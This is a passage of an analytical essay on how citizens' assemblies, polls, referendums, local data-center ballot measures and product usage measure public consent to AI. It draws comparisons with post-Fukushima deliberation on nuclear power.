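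On the first weekend, members heard from AI specialists and two members of parliament and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second, they reduced these to five issues, drafted proposals in small groups and debated them together. Where they had too many proposals, they voted to narrow them down. The organizers count 20 proposals, but the published list has 19.

The proposals for policymakers include a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI practices, a task force against cybercrime, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Members also wanted a label for work made by humans and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. They asked for more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theater so that people would keep meeting in person, a subject that surveys on AI rarely cover. The proposals give little detail. For example, members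 did not set a rate for the tax or explain how to show that AI had caused a job loss.

One proposal calls for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL hosted the assembly, and Marcel Salathé, a co-director of its AI Center, gave the introductory lecture. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey, so the members might have asked for this anyway. The request would still be more convincing if the assembly had met elsewhere.

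### Did the assembly want what the survey respondents wanted?

The Swiss project is a rare case of a survey and an assembly on AI in the same place at about the same time. Survey respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports the most popular priorities as shares of respondents. The 17% and 10% in the table are also shares of respondents, converted from shares of all answers.

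| Subject | Survey respondents | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 68% chose it as a priority | Courses on data protection; an audit body for good practice |
| Uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 40% chose it as a priority | No proposal specifically about it |
| Unemployment and support for workers | 17% chose it as a priority | Four proposals |
| Fair access to AI | 10% chose it as a priority | Part of an issue with four proposals |
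| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% very or extremely concerned | A federal task force |
| Telling users when they are dealing with a machine | 90% agreed | A label for human work |

Some of the mismatch comes from the format. The assembly gave its five issues roughly equal space, so the number of proposals on each issue doesn't measure how strongly members felt about it. Proposals also had to be things people in Switzerland could do, and they can do more about retraining than about a powerful model built in California. Members did raise loss of control in their preamble, which called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

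The agenda may also have mattered. The organizers' account of the expert sessions mentions how AI works, digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, but not the danger of losing control of AI. Most of the survey's respondents were also not members of the assembly. A legislator with only the survey would probably start with data protection, while one with only the assembly's text might start with the federal office, and each could claim public support.

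At the end, 39 members filled in an exit questionnaire and on average reported a more favorable view of AI than before. Deliberative polls found the same shift, but no control group answered this questionnaire.

### Other panels and assemblies

The smallest was the People's Panel on AI in Britain. According to HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), the Sortition Foundation selected 12 people by lottery to follow events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Their seven recommendations, listed in Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023), included a global body to govern AI, a training fund paid for by employers, and something like an aircraft's flight recorder for AI models, which developers would open when something went wrong.

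A platform for patient groups, scientists and industry held a citizens' jury on AI in health care in Ireland in late 2024. The jury's 24 members made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

Belgium's foreign ministry brought together 60 people for three weekends between February and April 2024, while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The presidency's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that 1,170 of the 16,200 people invited (7.2%) volunteered. Only three of the 60 dropped out. The organizers asked for a broad vision rather than specific recommendations, and the members wrote nine key messages. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, deepfakes to count as high-risk under the EU's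 AI Act, and suppliers to face financial penalties if their systems failed an assessment of environmental impact and social value.

On a five-point scale, the members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. In their joint text, they still warned of rising unemployment and lost pay. Either they feared these outcomes less than the wording suggests, or they kept concerns in the text that only some of them shared.

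Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended the sessions, explain the panel's results more harshly in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, arguing that the organizers used citizens to make existing policy look legitimate. The more than 40 experts included no trade unions or critical digital-rights groups, and the organizers changed the speakers for the last weekend because they thought members had been too negative about AI. If so, the choice of speakers partly explains the rise in trust. Petit and Oleart's account is less persuasive about the panel's text, in which members called monopolies in AI unsustainable and suggested exploring a universal basic income.

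In the United States, news coverage led to an assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX had reported in 2025 that city employees in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the county council then backed an assembly, and residents were paid $500 each to meet over three weekends in spring 2026. They passed 35 recommendations, each of which needed 80% of the vote. Members wanted people to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer emails, and an independent board to oversee the county's systems.

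The organizers sent out 15,000 letters, and the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes 40 residents starting work in May. KNKX counted 29 members, so more than a quarter may have dropped out, and this could have affected which recommendations passed. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have passed it.

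The facilitators limited discussion to what the county directly controls. Jessica Rhodes, a member who worried about data centers, told KNKX that the facilitators had been dismissive of environmental concerns. She and a few others wrote their own list, which the organizers eventually added to the report as an appendix.

In Germany, North Rhine-Westphalia's assembly of April to June 2026 considered how digital technology could help people live independently in old age, a question that pointed toward using AI. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, its members proposed an AI chatbot to answer questions about long-term care. In Brussels, about 65 residents considered responsible digital technology in autumn 2026, as Hannaert (2026) reports in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*.

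### What can 40 people represent?

A poll of 40 people, the size of the Swiss assembly, would have a margin of error of about 15.5 points (0.98/√40). A vote of 24 to 16 would therefore mean that support in the population was probably between 45% and 75%. The margin would be about 18 points for Snohomish's 29 members and 28 points for the British panel's 12. Even these figures assume a purely random draw, but all the members had volunteered.

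A small group can also miss a minority. If 5% of a population shares some experience, such as having had an algorithm wrongly refuse them a benefit, there is about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that a random group of 40 includes none of them. In a group of 12, the chance is about 54%.

Defenders of assemblies reply that nobody should read them as polls. People accept a trial jury's verdict because the jurors heard the evidence and had to convince one another, not because 12 people can estimate what share of the country thinks the defendant is guilty. Nenad Stojanović, a political scientist who co-founded the association that designed the Swiss assembly, says the process "transforms intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". On this view, an assembly's useful product is a proposal with reasons that everyone else can examine, and its members need to be varied enough to raise the important objections.

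That is a reasonable defense, but anyone who relies on it can't also present the 20 Swiss proposals as what Switzerland wants. The comparison with juries is also imperfect, because a jury answers a narrow question under rules of evidence and its verdict has legal force. Whether assemblies should have similar power is a separate dispute.

A high voting threshold partly makes up for an assembly's small size. Suppose that half of Snohomish's residents would support a recommendation after the same three weekends. The chance that at least 24 of 29 randomly chosen members would vote for it is less than 1 in 3,000. If 70% would support it, the chance is still only about 9%. A recommendation that passes is therefore unlikely to be one that most informed residents would reject, but many popular ones will fail. This calculation assumes that members vote independently, which they don't after three weekends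 of discussion, so the threshold protects less against unpopular recommendations than these figures suggest.

### Who had to answer?

Two well-known assemblies on other subjects show how much an assembly's effect depends on whether the government adopts its proposals. President Emmanuel Macron set up France's Citizens' Convention on Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which began in 2018 over a fuel tax. Its 150 members made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

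The Irish parliament set up its Citizens' Assembly in 2016, with 99 members and a judge as chair. The resolution creating it committed the government to respond to every recommendation. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted supported legal abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee studied the result, and in a May 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional amendment that had all but banned abortion. The two percentages are close, but the votes were on different questions, and with 99 members the assembly's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. The assembly gave politicians a proposal and some confidence that voters might accept it, and the referendum authorized the change.

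Among the AI assemblies, Snohomish comes closest to the Irish arrangement. The council agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Councilmembers told KNKX that they would consider making the proposals law, and in July the council formally recognized the assembly's work, as Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*. But the council can still reject the recommendations, and Jared Mead, who had co-sponsored the resolution supporting the assembly, predicted that some ideas would be "crazy and unimplementable".

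The other organizers had less influence over anyone in power. A university center ran the Swiss assembly and offered the proposals as a basis for academic and political debate. No authority had promised to reply to the British panel, so at its closing event Davies asked the audience which recommendations they could commit to championing. In Belgium, a foreign ministry official promised to pass the work on to politicians. However, EU negotiators had settled the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the Belgian panel first met, so the panel's request about deepfakes came too late to affect the law. The members also complained in their report that the Belgian media had shown little interest.

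Some politicians and academics now want larger assemblies with official backing. In December 2025, the Irish parliament's committee on AI called for a Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that this was one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report. The committee repeated the request in its second report in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, argued that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action". That was true of abortion, where the constitution required a referendum. AI policy mostly consists of ordinary laws and budgets, so a government could receive an AI assembly's report without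 having to hold a referendum.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI, independent of governments and AI companies. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report that asks the British government for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. The assembly's members would be chosen by lottery, but the report's recommendations came from a one-day event with 99 stakeholders, many from government, the health service, finance and universities.

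A permanent assembly could start work within weeks of an incident, while legislators were still deciding. Snohomish's members first met about nine months after the news reports that prompted the project, and Ireland's referendum came about a year and a half after its assembly first met. Support for gun laws has fallen back in less time than that. However, a permanent assembly's members would have been following the same alarming news as everyone else.

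## Did polls, referendums and deliberation agree after the Fukushima accident?

No country has followed an AI incident with polls, a referendum and a mini-public on the same technology. The closest comparison is nuclear power. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. Pollsters had begun interviewing people about the accident within two weeks. Over the next six and a half years, Italy and Switzerland held votes on nuclear power, while Japan and South Korea each asked a random sample of citizens to deliberate about it.

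### The polls

WIN-Gallup, a network of polling firms, surveyed about 34,000 people in 47 countries between March 21 and April 10, 2011. According to Together Magazine, 49% favored nuclear power and 43% opposed it, compared with 57% and 32% before the accident. The pollsters got the "before" figures by asking people after the accident what they had thought before it, as Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011) describes. The poll may therefore understate the change, if some people who had just turned against reactors remembered always having doubts, or overstate it, if others claimed earlier support they never felt.

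Ipsos (2011) surveyed 18,787 adults in 24 countries that spring and found that 61% opposed nuclear power. Of those opponents, 26% (16% of all respondents) said they had decided recently because of the events in Japan. Opposition was 18 points higher than in WIN-Gallup's survey, but the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. Ipsos asked people to rate each way of producing electricity, and nuclear power presumably looks worse next to solar power than it does alone.

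An Asahi Shimbun survey in seven countries in May 2011 is better evidence of change because its results can be compared with figures from before the accident. Kyodo News' *Opposition to nuclear power grows after Fukushima disaster* (2011) reports that opposition rose from 18% to 42% in Japan, from 27% to 45% in South Korea and from 56% to 81% in Germany. Most countries had about 1,000 respondents, so these changes are far outside the margin of error. Distance from the accident evidently didn't determine the reaction, since opposition rose about as much in Germany as in Japan. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had governed, so newly worried people heard from politicians with a plan. Within months, parliament voted to close every German reactor by the end of 2022.

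By contrast, 57% of Americans favored nuclear power in March 2012, the same share as in early March 2011, just before the accident, according to Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012). Support may have dipped in between. Ramana (2011) cites a CBS News poll, taken soon after the accident began, in which 43% approved of building new reactors, down from 57% in 2008, but warns that polls from this period are not strictly comparable. By summer 2011, GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear power grows* (2011), a survey in 23 countries, found little effect on opinion in the United States or Britain.

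A later poll in 24 countries found that support for nuclear power had risen in 21 of them since the weeks after the accident, according to NS Energy. Support rose most in the United States, to 66%, while in Germany it was 26%. In Japan, however, 70% wanted to rely less on nuclear power in spring 2012, as the country's last operating reactors went offline, many more than in the weeks after the meltdown, according to Pew Research Center (2012). Eight in ten thought the government had handled the crisis badly.

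In *After Fukushima*, an Ipsos report on the first year, Wallard, Duffy and Cornick (2012) predicted that every country would have a "before" and an "after", as with mad cow disease. That was true of Japan, where the change lasted, but the American figures showed a brief dip or none. A government therefore could not tell from the polls alone how long to wait for opinion to settle.

### Italy: a vote after three months

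In November 1987, eighteen months after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted by large majorities to repeal three laws that helped the nuclear industry. None of the questions asked whether to shut the country's reactors, but all the reactors had closed by 1990. In 2008, Silvio Berlusconi's government set out to revive nuclear power and proposed up to ten new reactors.

Italian opponents of nuclear power began collecting signatures for a referendum in 2010, before the accident, but the accident changed the conditions under which people voted. The government suspended its plans for new reactors and then amended the law, hoping to make the referendum unnecessary. Berlusconi said openly that a vote so soon after Fukushima would rule out nuclear power for years. The country's highest appeal court let the vote go ahead with a reworded question. On June 12 and 13, 2011, about 94% of voters chose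 to repeal the law allowing new reactors.

No poll found opposition close to the referendum's 94%, and the referendum's rules explain much of the difference. An Italian vote to repeal a law counts only if more than half of eligible voters take part, so supporters of the law had a better chance of winning by staying home than by voting no. Turnout was about 55%, which means roughly half of all eligible Italians voted for repeal. The share of the population that agreed with them could have been anywhere from half to 94%. In the later 24-country poll, 29% of Italians supported nuclear power, which suggests that the true share was around 70%.

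The ballot also included two questions on privatizing water services and one on a law that protected Berlusconi from trial, and these surely brought out people who cared little about reactors. The timing probably helped too, since no repeal referendum had reached the required turnout since 1995. But an Italian majority had voted the same way eighteen months after Chernobyl, and most Italians still opposed nuclear power in the later poll. The accident may have raised the turnout and the margin without creating the majority. The vote was binding, and Italy still generates no nuclear power.

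### Japan: several answers in one summer

In June 2012, the Japanese government asked the public to consider three scenarios for 2030, in which nuclear reactors would supply 0%, 15%, or 20 to 25% of the country's electricity (Energy and Environment Council, *Options for Energy and the Environment*, 2012). The share had been 26% in 2010 (The Japan Times, 2012). Over the next six weeks the government held hearings, invited written comments and commissioned a deliberative poll, so the results of these methods can be compared directly.

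*Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) reports that 89,124 people sent in comments and nearly 90% of them wanted to phase out nuclear power. Campaigners had urged people to write in, and enormous crowds were protesting outside the prime minister's office every Friday at the time. In the telephone survey of 6,849 people that began the deliberative poll, 54% supported the zero scenario and 46% supported the 15% scenario. People rated each scenario separately, so they could support more than one.

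From that sample, 285 people completed the poll at a meeting in Tokyo on August 4 and 5. In its official report (2012), the poll's executive committee counted a person as preferring a scenario if they supported it and rated it above the other two.

| Preferred scenario for 2030 | Telephone survey, July | On arrival, August | After deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear power | 32.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
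| 15% | 16.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| 20–25% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| Two or three scenarios equally | 23.9% | 13.7% | 15.4% |
| None | 13.7% | 13.7% | 9.5% |

Support for the zero scenario rose 14 points, while support for the highest scenario stayed the same. The gain came largely from people who had begun with no single preference. More than half of it came between the telephone call and the first morning of the event, before participants had met. They had received briefing material in those weeks, but they had also seen the protests on the news, and the organizers did not question a control group over the same period.

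In the ratings themselves, by contrast, support for zero rose only after participants arrived. The share who supported it, whatever they thought of the other scenarios, was 60% in July, 60% on arrival and 67% at the end. One interpretation is that reading made people choose among scenarios they had liked equally, and more people then came to support zero through discussion. The share who put safety first also rose, from 68% in the initial survey to 81% at the end, according to *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations*, a news analysis. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' average trust was about 2.5 for information from the government and 1.7 for information from the power companies.

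The sample had flaws that worked in opposite directions. In July, support for zero was already about 6 points higher among participants than in the telephone sample as a whole. But 67% of participants were men, compared with 47% of the telephone sample, and at the end about 40% of the men preferred zero, compared with about 60% of the women. If the meeting had had the same mix of men and women as the telephone survey, final support for zero would have been about 51% instead of 47%.

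The results of all these methods leaned away from nuclear power, but the figures ranged from 47% to nearly 90%. A government panel set up to interpret the results concluded that at least half of citizens wanted a society that did not depend on nuclear power. In September, the ruling Democratic Party adopted a goal of ending nuclear power during the 2030s. Shimomura Ken'ichi, an official who helped draft the strategy, told White he thought that without the consultation and the protests, the government would have chosen the 15% scenario.

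The strategy barely outlasted the year. Under pressure from industry, the prefecture that stored the country's spent fuel and the United States, the cabinet agreed only to take it "into account". In December the Democratic Party lost a national election. The new government reviewed energy policy without using the results of the consultation, and in April 2014 it again declared nuclear power an important source of electricity. White, who used to work for an anti-nuclear organization, explains the reversal by pointing to exit polls, which showed that most voters still wanted a phase-out but that the issue did not decide their vote.

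### Switzerland: two votes in six months

Swiss voters rejected one plan to phase out nuclear power and then accepted another. On November 27, 2016, 54% rejected a Green Party proposal to close each reactor after 45 years of operation. On May 21, 2017, 58% accepted an energy law that banned new reactors and let existing ones run for as long as they were safe.

The two votes asked different questions, which can explain the different results. The form of consent and the time since Fukushima cannot, because both votes were binding and they were only six months apart. The Greens' proposal would have forced three of the country's five reactors to close in 2017, and a voter could reasonably find that too sudden and still not want new ones built. The government had also recommended rejecting that proposal and accepting the 2017 law, so some people may simply have followed its advice. The 2017 result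 is weaker evidence about reactors in particular, because the law also contained subsidies for renewable energy and targets for using less energy, and people could not vote on the parts separately.

### South Korea: two half-built reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to cancel Shin-Gori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction near the city of Ulsan. Builders had finished 29.5% of the work and spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. Moon suspended the work for three months and appointed a committee to organize a public deliberation instead of cancelling the reactors. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that the company expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won.

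The committee first interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. About 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop, and 36% were undecided, so 57% of those with an opinion favored finishing. The committee then invited 500 people to deliberate, of whom 471 stayed to the end. They received a 70-page sourcebook in which each side wrote its own chapter, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation. After about a month of study, they met for a final three days in October, and 59.5% voted to finish the reactors. Deliberation seems to have helped the undecided make up their minds, in much the same proportions as everyone else.

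Moon accepted the result and asked those who had supported his promise to respect it too, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. But 53% of the same 471 people also wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power. This majority deserves less weight because it was narrower and most of the discussion had been about the reactors. Still, the larger group in both South Korea and Japan wanted less nuclear power overall, although the usual summary is that deliberation turned the Japanese against it and the Koreans in favor of it. The Koreans also had to decide about two particular reactors on which a great deal of money had already been spent.

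The money already spent was not necessarily a bad reason to finish the reactors. It could not be recovered, so it did not justify finishing them by itself, but it meant that finishing them would cost much less than building an equivalent plant from nothing. Participants also named a stable power supply as a main reason. Time could have contributed too, since six and a half years had passed since Fukushima, compared with 17 months at the time of the Japanese poll. But an earthquake had struck less than 50 kilometers from the reactors only a year before.

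The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticizes the process for allowing too little time and neglecting people who lived near the plant. A random national sample almost guarantees that neglect, because Ulsan has about 2% of South Korea's population and a proportional sample of 471 would include only about 11 people from the city. In a later deliberation, in 2020, 81.4% of a panel of residents approved more storage for spent fuel at the Wolseong plant, but opponents called the result invalid because the panel had excluded people from Ulsan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. The choice of who counts as affected can therefore determine the result before deliberation starts.

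The 2017 recommendation to resume construction lasted because the builders went back to work. The preference for less nuclear power was easier to discard, and Yoon Suk-yeol abandoned the phase-out after winning the presidency in 2022.

### What carries over to AI

The choice of question mattered most in Switzerland and South Korea, where people wanted to keep existing or half-finished reactors but not to expand nuclear power. People may well make the same distinction about AI, accepting the chatbots they already use while opposing the development of much more powerful systems. A survey or ballot that asks about "AI" in general would not show this distinction.

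Deliberation does not reliably calm people after an accident either. Japanese participants became more opposed to nuclear power, even though the organizers gave them the arguments for keeping it. A mini-public that met after an AI incident could likewise become more worried without having deliberated badly. Its effect on policy would still depend on the next election, since in both Japan and South Korea a new government dropped the policies its predecessor had drawn from the deliberation.

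A vote on AI would probably be less durable than the Italian vote on nuclear power. The reactors Italians rejected in 2011 were recognizably the same kind of machine as those they had rejected in 1987, but a 2023 vote on chatbots would have concerned products that their makers have since replaced several times. A ban would also have had to say whether it covered AI agents. A reactor has one site and one owner, and a government can see whether anyone is building one, whereas an AI model trained abroad can reach its citizens over the internet.

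The Korean pause would also be hard to copy with AI models. One company stopped work on two reactors for three months at a known cost, and no competitor could finish them in the meantime. If a government suspended one company's AI model while a panel deliberated, people could switch to another company's model the same day. Data centers are the closest match to the reactors, because each has a site, an owner and neighbors who can say whether they want it.

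Consumers also can't tell nuclear electricity from any other kind, so Italians gave up nothing they could notice when they voted for repeal. More than a billion people use AI products directly, and many would notice a ban immediately. That gives them a reason to weigh AI's benefits, which could make a vote against AI after an incident less lopsided than the one in Italy.

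## Do votes and everyday use count as consent?

If people have already agreed to AI or refused it, there is little point in polling them or choosing 40 of them by lottery to discuss it. Some argue that voters decide this at elections, and others that more than a billion people have agreed by using AI products.

### The data-center votes of November 2026

In the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026, dozens of communities voted directly on data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. In 40 of them, the side that wanted to limit data centers won. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts the measures for Ballotpedia, a site that tracks American elections. They differed a great deal in what they could do:

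| What voters decided on | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans on data centers | 17 | All passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning rules, financial guarantees or voter approval for large projects | 5 | All passed |
| Permission for particular sites or projects | 6 | All failed |
| Non-binding questions | 9 | All went against data centers |
| A review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed, the industry's only win |

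The communities that voted are not a cross-section of the country. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had 7 (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and Wilmington, Ohio, alone had four. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes some places where voters were rejecting an existing project and others where they were acting in advance, after seeing what happened to their neighbors. A town where nobody had proposed a data center or organized against one usually had no vote, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates how united Americans are.

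Still, opposition is widespread. The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own community. A Bowling Green State University poll that month found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote.

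These results also fit the Annenberg survey from the summer, in which 61% opposed a data center in their area, 14% supported one and 25% did neither. A ballot doesn't offer a "neither" option, so those 25% would have had to pick a side or not vote. If they had all voted and split evenly, opposition would have been about 73%, and if none of them had voted, it would have been about 81%.

The largest margins call for caution because they can come from a small share of residents. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The city has about 60,000 residents, including children and others who can't vote, so roughly one resident in six voted for the ban. In Trenton, Ohio, only 1,277 of 8,197 registered voters voted in the November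 2025 city election. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) reports that 336 valid signatures, about 4% of registered voters, backed a petition for a ban. The council refused to put it on the ballot until a court ordered it to. The ban then passed with more than 70% of the vote.

### What a local vote settles

A binding local vote gives or refuses authorization in the full sense. Monterey Park's ban stands until the city's voters reverse it. The people who would have lived near a data center made the decision, for reasons that mostly concern neighbors. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise. None of these is an objection to chatbots, so someone can vote for a ban and use ChatGPT without contradicting themselves.

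A town's vote has little effect beyond the town, however. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by 2,710 to 1,371 that the city needs their approval before it creates any large tax-incentive district, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The measure restricts only future projects, not the data center project the city already had (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). City-level restrictions like this one carry less weight than a state ban, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). A company that loses in one town can try the next. A town vote also leaves out everyone elsewhere who would have used the data center or paid for its electricity, whereas South Korea's national deliberation on nuclear reactors gave little voice to people living near the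 plant.

A company can't treat the absence of a vote as consent, because residents sometimes seek a vote and don't get one. In Independence, Missouri, opponents tried to force a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, but a judge ruled that the ordinance was not subject to one. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that residents were challenging, and the mayor pointed out that the council could now pass another without waiting for a vote. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed.

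### Has any state or country voted on AI itself?

No American state seems to have held a vote on AI. Treisman (2026), in *Where voters stand on state ballot measures*, reports that voters considered 146 statewide measures in the 2026 midterm cycle, on subjects from abortion to guns. AI does not appear to have been one of them.

Several campaigns tried to put AI or data center measures on the ballot and failed. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would have banned large data centers across the state. Its sponsors had 76,626 of the roughly 413,000 signatures they needed and now hope for a vote in 2027, according to *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). A proposed California commission to oversee AI companies also missed the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. An initiative on children's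 safety with AI, proposed by James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, failed for lack of signatures, according to Hackeling (2026), in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26185*.

OpenAI had filed its own ballot measure on chatbots and then negotiated a compromise with Common Sense Media. A critic told the Los Angeles news site LAist that if voters approved the compromise, later changes would need two-thirds of the legislature, which could make it very hard to respond to new dangers. This is a drawback of deciding AI policy by initiative, because a rule that keeps politicians from undoing the voters' decision also makes its mistakes hard to fix, and chatbots change much faster than most things people vote on. It also matters who writes the question, and a company that can pay for hundreds of thousands of signatures is in a good position to write one.

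The nearest thing to a state-level vote on AI took place in the Swiss canton of Zurich. On November 30, 2025, voters there rejected an initiative for a "fundamental right to digital integrity", as well as the cantonal parliament's alternative (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025). The text that Kanton Zürich published includes a right not to be judged by a machine, but also rights to be forgotten, to live offline and not to be monitored, and nobody could vote on these separately. In 2023, about 94% of Geneva's voters approved a shorter list of digital rights that did not mention judgment by machines. The clause on machines might explain some of the difference, but so might any of the other rights.

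Switzerland may later hold a national vote on an initiative that would make providers of online platforms, search engines and generative AI systems protect people's fundamental rights, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The initiative's supporters have until September 3, 2027, to collect 100,000 signatures.

### Elections and campaign money

The result of an election for governor or Congress is little evidence of voters' views on AI unless many of them chose a candidate because of it. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a study for a climate campaign, found that AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance to Americans in March 2026, although it was rising faster than any other. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that data centers were not among the top issues for most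 midterm voters either.

An issue can decide an election without a majority caring about it. Suppose 5% of voters choose a governor on data centers alone and all oppose them, while the other 95% vote on prices and split evenly. The candidate who promises a moratorium wins with 52.5%, whatever the other 95% think of data centers. If that 95% had leaned slightly toward the other candidate because of prices, the candidate promising the moratorium could have lost.

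Of the 34 candidates for governor whose victories the Associated Press had called by November 6, 32 supported tighter rules on data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. These victories don't necessarily show a mandate, because where both candidates promised restrictions, voters could not choose between restricting data centers and leaving them alone. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley at first opposed any moratorium but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Public opinion probably affected policy in Wisconsin before anyone voted, because both candidates were trying to anticipate it. If so, the campaign is better evidence of public opinion than the result, though it shows only what politicians thought voters wanted.

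Campaign spending also makes the votes harder to interpret. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. On the industry's side, Leading the Future, a political committee funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on races across the country with little success, according to Ruddock. The industry's losses despite that spending suggest the opposition was real. But the ads probably also made some people care about data centers who otherwise wouldn't have, so the vote partly reflects the campaign.

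Candidates and their allies also spent heavily on ads made with AI, most of which were not about AI. If a fabricated video helps a candidate win, the result doesn't show what voters think of the technology used to make it. The video may even make the result count for less as consent to anything else, just as a patient's signature on a consent form counts for less if the surgeon lied to her.

### More than a billion users

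OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, while American polls on AI were turning more negative. One way to resolve the conflict is to treat what people choose as better evidence of what they want than what they say, an approach economists call revealed preference. Answering a poll has no consequences for the respondent, whereas a user spends time and sometimes money, and suffers if the AI's answer is wrong.

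Users also choose repeatedly. Someone who asks a chatbot for help every day has seen it fail and can stop at any time, while a voter gets a say only every few years. Regular users also have far more direct experience of the product than members of a citizens' assembly can gain in two weekends. Nobody is outvoted, because people who dislike the product can choose not to use it. Compared with repeated use, telling a pollster that AI is bad for society might seem to express little more than a mood.

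Some of the apparent conflict comes from how OpenAI counts users. It counts them worldwide, and people in many countries are more positive about AI than Americans are. Its figure also treats a person who asks one question a week the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. And it can't distinguish people who refuse to use ChatGPT on principle from people who have never heard of it, because it counts neither.

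Polls also cover more than the user's own experience. Some people in the ABC poll must have called AI good for them but bad for society. Only 3% called AI extremely good for them, while 15% called it extremely bad.

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) provides the best evidence on how use relates to opinion. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 54% of those who hadn't used it at all. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and other characteristics. People who use AI often tend to have a better opinion of it, perhaps because experience makes them more favorable or because people who dislike AI avoid it.

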